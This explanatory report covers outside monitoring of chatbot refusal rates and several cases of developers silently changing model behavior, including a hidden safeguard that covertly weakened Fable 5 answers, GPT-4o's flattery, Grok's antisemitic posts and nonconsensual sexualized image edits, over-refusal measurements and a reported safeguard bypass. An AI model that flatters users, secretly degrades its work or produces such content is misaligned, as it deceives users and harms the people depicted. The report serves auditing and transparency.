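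Early studies compared model versions that were publicly known to differ. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. This approach takes thousands of queries, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that refusals fell in the newer GPT and Claude models but rose in the newer Qwen model. Unannounced updates are harder to study. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, warns that such updates make even a model identified by name "a moving target".

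### How AI Watchman works

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a public system for tracking refusals over time. The researchers chose 421 social issues, most of them research topics of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and matched them to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the system sends each page to a model, preceded by the words "repeat after me:". The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later Wikipedia edits couldn't affect the results.

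Wikipedia's neutral tone makes it a sensible choice, because a refusal probably reflects the subject and not the wording. As with the controlled tests, the rates don't describe ordinary use. These were the average rates in September 2025:

| System | Share of pages refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (a filter that flags text) | 2.4% |
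| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

Dai and colleagues take GPT-5's lower refusal rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less than earlier ones. However, GPT-4.1 gave excessive text length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. If those shares hold for September, the rates without length refusals are nearly equal, at about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason, because GPT-4.1 often repeated pages longer than some it refused.

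The system finds refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't comply with". The researchers compiled the list by reading each model's first round of answers, and they needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. Phrase lists can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a standard list with an assessment of what each answer delivered. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by the list and 20.9% by the assessment, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then helped. Claude Opus 5's rate was 7.0% by the list and 11.5% by the assessment, because it refused in a more conversational style.

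Some answers avoid the request without using a refusal phrase. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat English text about Taiwan. By April, it answered with different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's refusal rates don't count such substitutions, so a developer that replaced refusals with altered text would seem to have relaxed its rules.

### The unannounced changes it recorded

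Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. OpenAI had not announced a change. Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been testing a policy on one model.

The evidence for a policy change is weak, though. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise involved no more than four pages. GPT-4.1 was also inconsistent, sometimes answering and sometimes refusing 173 of the pages over the monitoring period, more than the roughly 120 it refused in an average round.

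On September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, or two pages out of ten. If two refusals were spread at random across two rounds of ten pages, both would fall in the same round about 47% of the time. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion reached 30% about a week later.

The researchers then sent some of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each, which the regular system doesn't do. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements", which it had never refused in the regular rounds, 75 times. A page that a model refuses 75% of the time will look acceptable in one round out of four, so a single attempt per page can easily mislead.

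Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably did increase. The repeated runs support this for GPT-4.1, but the evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also done repeated runs in August. The evidence for GPT-5's increase still comes from two pages. Texas legislators passed a bill on September 3 that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. The researchers mention it as a possible influence but have no evidence of a link beyond the timing.

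### How many prompts a monitor needs

A standard formula gives the number of prompts needed in each round to detect a change in the refusal rate:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the refusal rate before the change and p₂ is the rate after it. The 7.85 comes from two common requirements: an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). For a doubling from GPT-5's 1.2%:

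n = 7.85 × (0.01186 + 0.02342) / 0.012² ≈ 1,900

| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 1.2% | 2.4% | about 1,900 |
| 1.2% | 1.8% | about 6,400 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | about 78,000 |

AI Watchman's 3,121 pages are therefore enough to detect a doubling of GPT-5's overall rate, but not a doubling in most single categories, which have 60 pages on average. Checking 52 categories, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would also produce two or three false alarms per model in every round even if nothing had changed. A monitor can reduce these by requiring stronger evidence or by repeating the suspicious prompts, as AI Watchman did for abortion.

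The formula assumes a new sample of prompts in each round. Repeating the same prompts can reveal smaller changes if a model's answers rarely vary. This let Weidener and colleagues show with only 141 prompts that Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were almost identical.

Very rare interventions are hard to detect by random sampling. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an outsider would need about 10,000 randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of including even one affected case, and would still have to recognize it. Detection is much easier if the outsider knows which subject to test. If a rule affected 0.03% of all requests but 30% of those on one narrow subject, ten prompts on that subject would have a 97% chance of including an affected one.

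### Apps, APIs, languages and locations

Most audits use the API because software can send thousands of prompts through it, as *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes in a discussion of health questions. Most people use the app, where the answers may differ.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) studied refusals about 2,371 political figures, using 14 model setups and prompts of the form "Tell me about [Person X]" in the six official UN languages. About 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. A monitor that used only English would miss part of this pattern.

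Monitoring that counts only refusals would also miss omissions. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it often left out praise or accusations that at least 80% of the models included. Its answers were also shorter on average, which may explain some of the omissions.

In the study, "Gemini (UI)" refused far more often than "Gemini". Despite the "UI" label, the researchers tested it through the API rather than Google's app. They left the default safety filters on because app users can't turn them off. Frequent error messages suggest that the filters caused much of the gap, but they may not explain all of it because the two sets of results also came from different versions of Gemini. The grading was also imperfect. When the model replied that "Michael Collins" could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut, the AI grader counted the answer as a refusal.

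*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared apps with APIs by sending 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both in October 2025. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, labeled 18% of the answers from each app as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from GPT-5's. A separate classifier also found more moderation in the apps, but its rates were 82% and 58%. GPT-4o's labels agreed only slightly with those of human reviewers. The apps may well be stricter, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

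A model can refuse a request in its app but answer it through the API, or the reverse. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that, in its chat interface, refused all 15 requests to give an ethnonationalist claim a reliability score. Through the API, the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time. In another model family the refusals appeared through the API instead. Both kinds of refusal weakened in the next release.

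*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to API requests reduced the average gap between API and app scores only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The benchmarks measured abilities and biases more than refusals, but the result suggests that outsiders can't recreate an app through its API.

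A model's replies can also depend on the user's location. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models through connections in 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated German political statements 45% more often when the connection came from India than from Germany. A monitor that moved its server between rounds of testing could therefore mistake an effect of location for a change in policy.

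### Detecting silent changes

A cheaper kind of monitoring checks only whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. They recorded log probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to begin its answer with each of several tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods.

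In just over four months, researchers found 37 suspected changes, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities.

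A newer method needs only the model's visible output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two or more possible first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can tip the balance:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, with the model's randomness set as low as possible.
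2. Keep up to five prompts that produced more than one answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record the usual mix of answers.
4. Send them again every day and check whether the mix has changed.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, though most of the models were fairly cheap. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the start of the model's output.

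Neither method measures refusals. New hardware can trigger an alarm without affecting what a model declines, and a retrained safeguard classifier would trigger none if it still let the letter "x" through. This gap could be large. In the tests for *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, an input classifier stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. A monitor could run the cheap check every hour and send its full set of refusal prompts after each alarm, but it would also need to send the full set regularly to catch classifier changes that trigger no alarm.

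### Access, cost and accounts

Companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their chat apps, even for research, and technical barriers can also prevent it. Lipphardt and colleagues pasted in every prompt by hand because the sites blocked their attempts to automate the app tests.

Wang and colleagues automated their queries to the apps but sent no more than 150 every three hours. At that pace, a round of 1,900 prompts would take about 38 hours. A round of 78,000 would take 65 days, by which time the company could have changed the model again.

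The API is faster but can be expensive. Each AI Watchman round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds for all three would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and sending every prompt 100 times would raise that to more than $1.1 million. Sending short questions would cost much less than sending whole Wikipedia pages, but few research groups could afford to monitor many models closely for years.

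Differences between accounts are harder to control for. Wang and colleagues gave each company's test accounts the same settings and subscription and sent everything from one network, but they couldn't rule out that a company was sending some accounts to different versions of a model. Since OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts rated as higher risk, a monitor that regularly sends sensitive prompts might raise its own risk rating. The monitor could then get more refusals while other users saw no change.

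### What only the developer can reveal

Outsiders can sometimes work out which layer of a chatbot system changed. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) examines how chatbots handled election questions in ten languages. It reports that the web page code of Microsoft's Copilot pointed to a separate layer for blocking election answers, added in May 2024. Outsiders could therefore learn the date of the change and its likely mechanism, but not Microsoft's rule for blocking answers or the reasons for it.

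Asking the company may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

| Type of change | What outsiders can find | What only the developer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Many more refusals on a known subject | The approximate size and date | Whether it was deliberate, and why |
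| A different model under the same name | That something changed, often within days | What changed, if the provider keeps no public log |
| A retrained safeguard classifier | Different results on the prompts they test | The new rule and its effect on real users |
| A rule affecting 0.03% of traffic | Very little, unless they know the subject | That the rule exists |
| Stricter treatment of some accounts | Differences between accounts they control | The criteria and the number of people affected |

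A public change log can supply some of these explanations. Together AI recorded in its log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model, which explained one of the eight changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. Another log entry may explain two more. The researchers had no confirmed explanation for the other five.

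## Cases in which developers changed model behavior without telling users

Outside monitors can sometimes tell when a developer silently changed a model's behavior, but they rarely learn why. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, the reason became public, usually because users complained and the developer responded. Two of the cases below involve missing information more than secrecy. Anthropic announced a new classifier without saying how many more harmless requests it would block, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had rules against abusive images but did not enforce them in its product.

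| Case | Layer | How it came out | What would have helped users in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened Fable 5 answers about AI development, June 2026 | Adjustments to the prompt or model while it answers | Readers found a passage in the system card | A notice on each affected answer |
| Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier, June 2026 | Safeguard classifier | Anthropic announced it | The expected rise in false positives |
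| Grok's political instructions, 2025 | System prompt and the code around it | Users noticed odd replies or asked to see the prompt | An automatic public log of every change |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Trained model | Users noticed flattery | A full release note, including testers' doubts |
| ChatGPT rerouting, September 2025 | Routing between models | Users noticed different replies | A label on each rerouted reply |
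| Grok's image edits, January 2026 | Safeguards on image requests | The images appeared in public | Dated test results for those safeguards |

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. Page 13 described a safeguard for requests about building the most advanced language models, which the card called "frontier LLM development". The card's examples were systems for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training one model across many computers, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

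The card gave three examples of how the safeguard might work. The system could change the prompt before it reached the model. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model. In each case, a user would see an ordinary answer from Fable 5. According to the longer extract in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the original passage also said that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

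Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard could weaken responses to up to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they were large customers that together sent 3% of traffic, it could weaken responses to at most 1%. An AI research group needed to know what percentage of its own requests was affected, but it couldn't calculate that from Anthropic's two figures.

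Anthropic's staff knew about the safeguard well before launch. By then they had also given Claude models internal documents on it and interviewed them, as Anthropic describes in the amended card. Mythos 5 raised objections, and Anthropic says it resolved the central ones by launch. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model, but the launched version did not increase the measured signs of distress.

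Customers could easily have missed the safeguard. The card's executive summary mentions safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not this one. The launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, covered requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic promised there that users would know whenever one of these requests went to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed the same subjects on launch day. A reader of the announcement and the Axios article would reasonably have concluded that users would be notified of every reduction in quality.

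Anthropic's announcement also said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The second claim was wrong for users who received secretly weakened answers. Those answers involved no fallback, so a session with only weakened answers would have been in that group.

Readers of the card brought the passage to light. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it, and AI researchers and policy experts were protesting within hours of the release. Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." After the change, the apps would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

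### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account explaining why the company hid the safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer may have to make it block a wide range of similar requests, many of them harmless, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguard had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

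This is an advantage, but probably a smaller one than it seems. A well-funded competitor could give several models the same task and compare the results, which a lone researcher might never think to do. Competitors, like everyone else, could also learn from the card that the safeguard existed.

The problems caused by making the safeguard visible may also have been temporary, because by September frontier AI development was among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false positive rates. Anthropic may therefore have been choosing between hiding the safeguard and accepting a few weeks of extra mistakes or delay. It has not published false positive rates for the hidden and visible versions, so outsiders can't tell how many false positives the secrecy prevented.

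### What the critics objected to

Some critics worried that the safeguard could corrupt research. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to write training code for two model designs, and the safeguard weakens only the second answer. The second design may then perform worse because of its code, and the researcher may abandon a good idea. With a visible fallback, the researcher could discard the comparison or repeat it with another model.

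Hidden weakening is also a problem for benchmarks, because evaluators can't report scores with and without it, as they can with a fallback they can record. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' fears that Fable's restrictions would keep academics from testing the model properly or doing AI research in the public interest.

Users could also lose trust in many answers that the safeguard didn't affect. If 3% of Fable 5's traffic concerned machine learning, the safeguard would weaken about one in 100 of those answers. Without a notice, all 100 users would have reason to wonder whether theirs was the weakened one. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. The card's examples suggest a narrower target,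 but a cancer researcher who got a poor answer couldn't check whether the safeguard had caused it.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned". In Interconnects, he warned that a company could next have a model quietly manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe, though he noted that Anthropic had not done this. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had made it worse. That history may have made such fears more believable.

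Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while Anthropic's power grew. *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft banning the use of Windows to build competing software.

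Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but have weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. In the same passage of the card, it noted that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. That ban is a commercial rule as well as a possible safety measure.

After the reversal, the company also cited national security, telling Fortune that it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their chips and erode an American advantage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). These reasons may all be sincere, but the public record doesn't show how much each one mattered.

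Making the safeguard visible largely addressed the first two objections, because researchers could now recognize affected answers. It did little to resolve the third, and *Behold Mythos!* continued to object to the restriction itself. To judge whether the restriction mainly protects the public or the company, readers would need the classifier's written rules, a list of who is exempt, and an explanation of why the exemptions are safe.

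### What the system card did and didn't accomplish

The safeguard might have stayed secret for a long time without the passage on page 13. Random testing would probably have missed it, and even someone who got a weakened answer might have blamed the model rather than a safeguard. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's purpose, some possible methods and its estimated reach, which gave critics enough information to challenge it on the first day.

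But users could learn from the passage only that Fable 5 might weaken an answer. They also needed to know which answers it had weakened. More people would have read the passage if it had been on the first page, but they still wouldn't have known which answers were affected. With a notice on each weakened answer, they would have known, and Anthropic already used such notices for its other safeguards.

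If instant notices really would have helped competitors too much, Anthropic could have sent each organization a monthly count of its weakened answers. A research group would then have known to recheck its work without learning which wording had triggered the safeguard. The count would have come too late for some experiments and still given competitors a little information, but it would have been much better than no notice.

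The amended card, dated June 11, describes the visible safeguard and states that it should not affect the vast majority of AI research. It no longer gives an estimate of the share of traffic affected. Its change log lists the removal by Anthropic of a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard, but does not give the footnote's contents. A short passage on the model's welfare still describes the original safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

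Anthropic replaced the card's original text, which made later mistakes easier. On June 11, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 had silently switched AI researchers to a less capable model, but the original card had said that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Readers can still check this because Willison and Lambert quoted the passage before the change.

The visible safeguards also changed, or at least behaved inconsistently, that same week. On June 10, asking "What is protein?" sent an Understanding AI writer to the weaker model, but Fable 5 answered the question normally by the time the writer's article appeared. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier, or the same classifier may have given a different result. A dated log of classifier updates would have helped readers tell which had happened.

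### The government-prompted change of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government forced a much larger change. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an order to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

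Users got clear notice of this change. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) reports that a script sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute first failed at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. The error message recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to an explanation.

The reason for the order was much harder to learn. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government had not published it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The public therefore depended largely on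 Anthropic, the company under restriction, to explain the government's reasons.

That account became more complete over time. On June 12, Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that the report came from Amazon researchers and that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still considered the finding minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It may well be right, but people who read only the June 12 statement didn't know about the exploit code.

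The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Before customers regained access, Anthropic disclosed that the classifier caught the reported technique over 99% of the time and warned of more false positives in coding, so this disclosure was far better timed than the one about the hidden safeguard.

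The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. For false positives, Anthropic gave only the direction of the change, not its size. A programmer who sends 200 harmless requests a day would see four fallbacks at a 2% false positive rate, six at 3% and 20 at 10%. Many programmers would tolerate an increase from 2% to 3% but switch models if the rate rose to 10%. Mercor's comparison of the two releases was more informative about this drawback than the announcement was.

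Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence from outside the company, but readers have only Anthropic's summary of it. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the public would also benefit from knowing why the government suspended the model and then restored it.

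A developer can explain much of this without publishing the bypass itself. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate the severity of such techniques. The draft had four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how much the technique lets a user do beyond what existing tools already allow.
2. **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
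3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

A published rating would have let readers compare Anthropic's view of the June report with the government's. By Anthropic's account, the technique would score low on the first criterion. But a company has an incentive to rate flaws in its own product as minor, so its rating would be more credible if the researchers who found the flaw or a government tester also published ratings.

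Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of serious bypasses and to share the resulting safeguards for independent testing. Users would get a notice when the classifier blocked a request. The public would not learn from either commitment when a government had asked for a change. A useful public record would give the date of the government's request, the agency and its legal authority, what the agency asked for, what the developer changed, and the expected effect on harmless requests. Developers might have to delay some of these details for security reasons, but they could usually disclose without delay that a request had been made.

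Anthropic's August announcement about biology was helpful because it named the affected subjects. Anthropic told users to expect fewer fallbacks on lab results, symptoms and educational questions, but continued fallbacks on virology, toxicology and molecular design. A nurse or a drug researcher could tell from this whether Fable 5 had become more useful for their work.

### Grok's changing instructions in 2025

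xAI's problems in 2025 came mainly from the system prompt, which a single employee could change within minutes. In February, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking for approval. The company removed it after users pointed it out.

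On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company did not name the person responsible. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised stricter review of changes and round-the-clock monitoring.

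In July, xAI's published prompts showed that the company had added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. But in its apology, xAI mainly blamed an update to code that ran before requests reached the model. For 16 hours, old instructions in that code had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by X users. A published prompt therefore helps only if it includes every instruction the live system receives, wherever the company stores it.

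The log would also have to be automatic, because an employee who skips internal review is unlikely to write a public notice about it. If the software had published each change as it took effect, users could have matched Grok's strange replies in May to a new instruction that same morning. Some instructions may need to stay private for security reasons, but the log could still show when they changed.

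### OpenAI's GPT-4o update and rerouted chats

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and encouraged doubtful ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this signal may have weakened the ones that kept flattery in check.

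Before the release, some expert testers inside OpenAI had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its other tests and trials with users looked good. After the complaints, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the old model the next day. The full reversal took about 24 hours.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not actively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations. Mentioning the new training signal and the testers' doubts in the notes would have given users a reason to be wary of the model's praise. The card that OpenAI published for its August 2026 update to ChatGPT comes closer to this kind of disclosure.

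A refusal rate would not have exposed the problem, because a model that agrees too readily with its users may well refuse them less often. The rate could have improved as the advice got worse. Developers therefore need to report important changes in behavior even when the refusal rate stays the same.

OpenAI gave more warning before its next disputed change. On September 2, 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different one. Later that month, users noticed that replies to emotional messages had changed and worked out that a different model was writing some of them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, and that ChatGPT would name the active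 model if asked.

As with Fable 5, a public document had described the change in advance, but nothing on the screen marked the affected replies. Users would ask about a switch only if they already suspected one. The announcement's main example, acute distress, also suggested a narrower rule than "sensitive and emotional topics". It would have helped most to label each rerouted message and plainly describe the topics that triggered rerouting. OpenAI could have worded the label gently, since some readers would be in distress.

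### Grok's image safeguards in January 2026

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualization of children. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, however, users on X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to remove or replace their clothing. It produced many sexualized images of women without their consent, and some of children. The images came to light because Grok posted them publicly, where the people in them could see them.

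X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested Grok after the announcement and still obtained sexualized images in most of their attempts, including when they told it the person had not consented.

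The public could be misled about Grok without any secret change to the model. People who read the policy could reasonably have assumed that Grok refused these requests, and people who read the January announcement could have assumed that it now did. If xAI had published a catch rate for harmful image edits before releasing the feature, regulators would have had a reason to act before the images spread. After the fix, xAI could have reported how many requests from the same set of harmful edits Grok declined before and after January 14. The Reuters test shows that outsiders could have checked such a claim within days.

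## Model versions trained or configured to refuse less

Ordinary users exposed most of the changes to Fable 5, Grok and ChatGPT because they could see the results. Developers also run versions that refuse less than the public model, but few people besides the developer and its chosen customers can prompt those versions. Everyone else has to learn about them from announcements, help pages and, since 2026, the record of a lawsuit.

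### Retrained models, lifted filters and internal test versions

Retraining a model to stop refusing something may also change behavior the developer meant to leave alone, as an update to GPT-4o did in April 2025. Test results from the public version therefore may not apply to the retrained one. The developer should disclose which tests it reran, including tests on subjects it didn't intend to change, and how the results differ from the public version's.

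Removing a filter that runs outside the model doesn't change the model itself. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so readers already have many of the test results they need. Anthropic ran its main refusal tests for Fable 5.1 with the production classifiers off, so the results may describe the version vetted customers get better than the public one. Readers still need to know which filters are off, who can use the model that way and what monitoring remains.

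A version meant to refuse nothing and used only for testing inside the company has no customers to notify. Besides the test results that Bowen and colleagues want published, the public needs to know how often the version still refuses and how the company protects it from theft and from misuse by staff.

Companies can obscure which of these practices they used by calling any of them "without safeguards". Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards" on a cybersecurity benchmark. The table doesn't specify whether Anthropic only turned off the filters or also used a model without trained refusals.

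### What is public about Claude Gov

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of custom models for US national security agencies. It said that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Agencies had already been using the models for about three months.

Lifting this refusal may be sensible. A model may well be right to refuse when a member of the public pastes in a document marked top secret and asks for a summary, but the same refusal is a false positive for an analyst with the proper clearance. A developer can remove it for the analyst and keep it for everyone else, provided the agency controls who logs in.

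Anthropic also said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but it gave no results. A model built to refuse less should score differently on at least some of those tests, and readers need to know which scores changed and by how much.

Far more became public in court, after the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the terms of use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial Claude: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and can intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

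The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These details reveal more about Claude Gov's limits than the announcement does.

The order also covers testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Anthropic answers questions and requests but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

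### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have published much more about the reduced-refusal versions they offer to companies and researchers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 but still published a full system card for it. A company can evidently report tests of a model the public can't use.

Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Readers can compare the two versions to estimate how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

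If every interrupted task failed, the safeguards interrupted about 0.9% of tasks (0.7 ÷ 75.3). If a fallback model solved half of the interrupted tasks, the share was closer to 3%. Both estimates assume that the interrupted tasks had average difficulty, and the 0.7-point gap could also be due to chance. For cybersecurity and protein design, the page lists only the Mythos score, so readers can't make the same estimate where safeguards matter most.

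Security teams get access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which the company divided into three tiers in October:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
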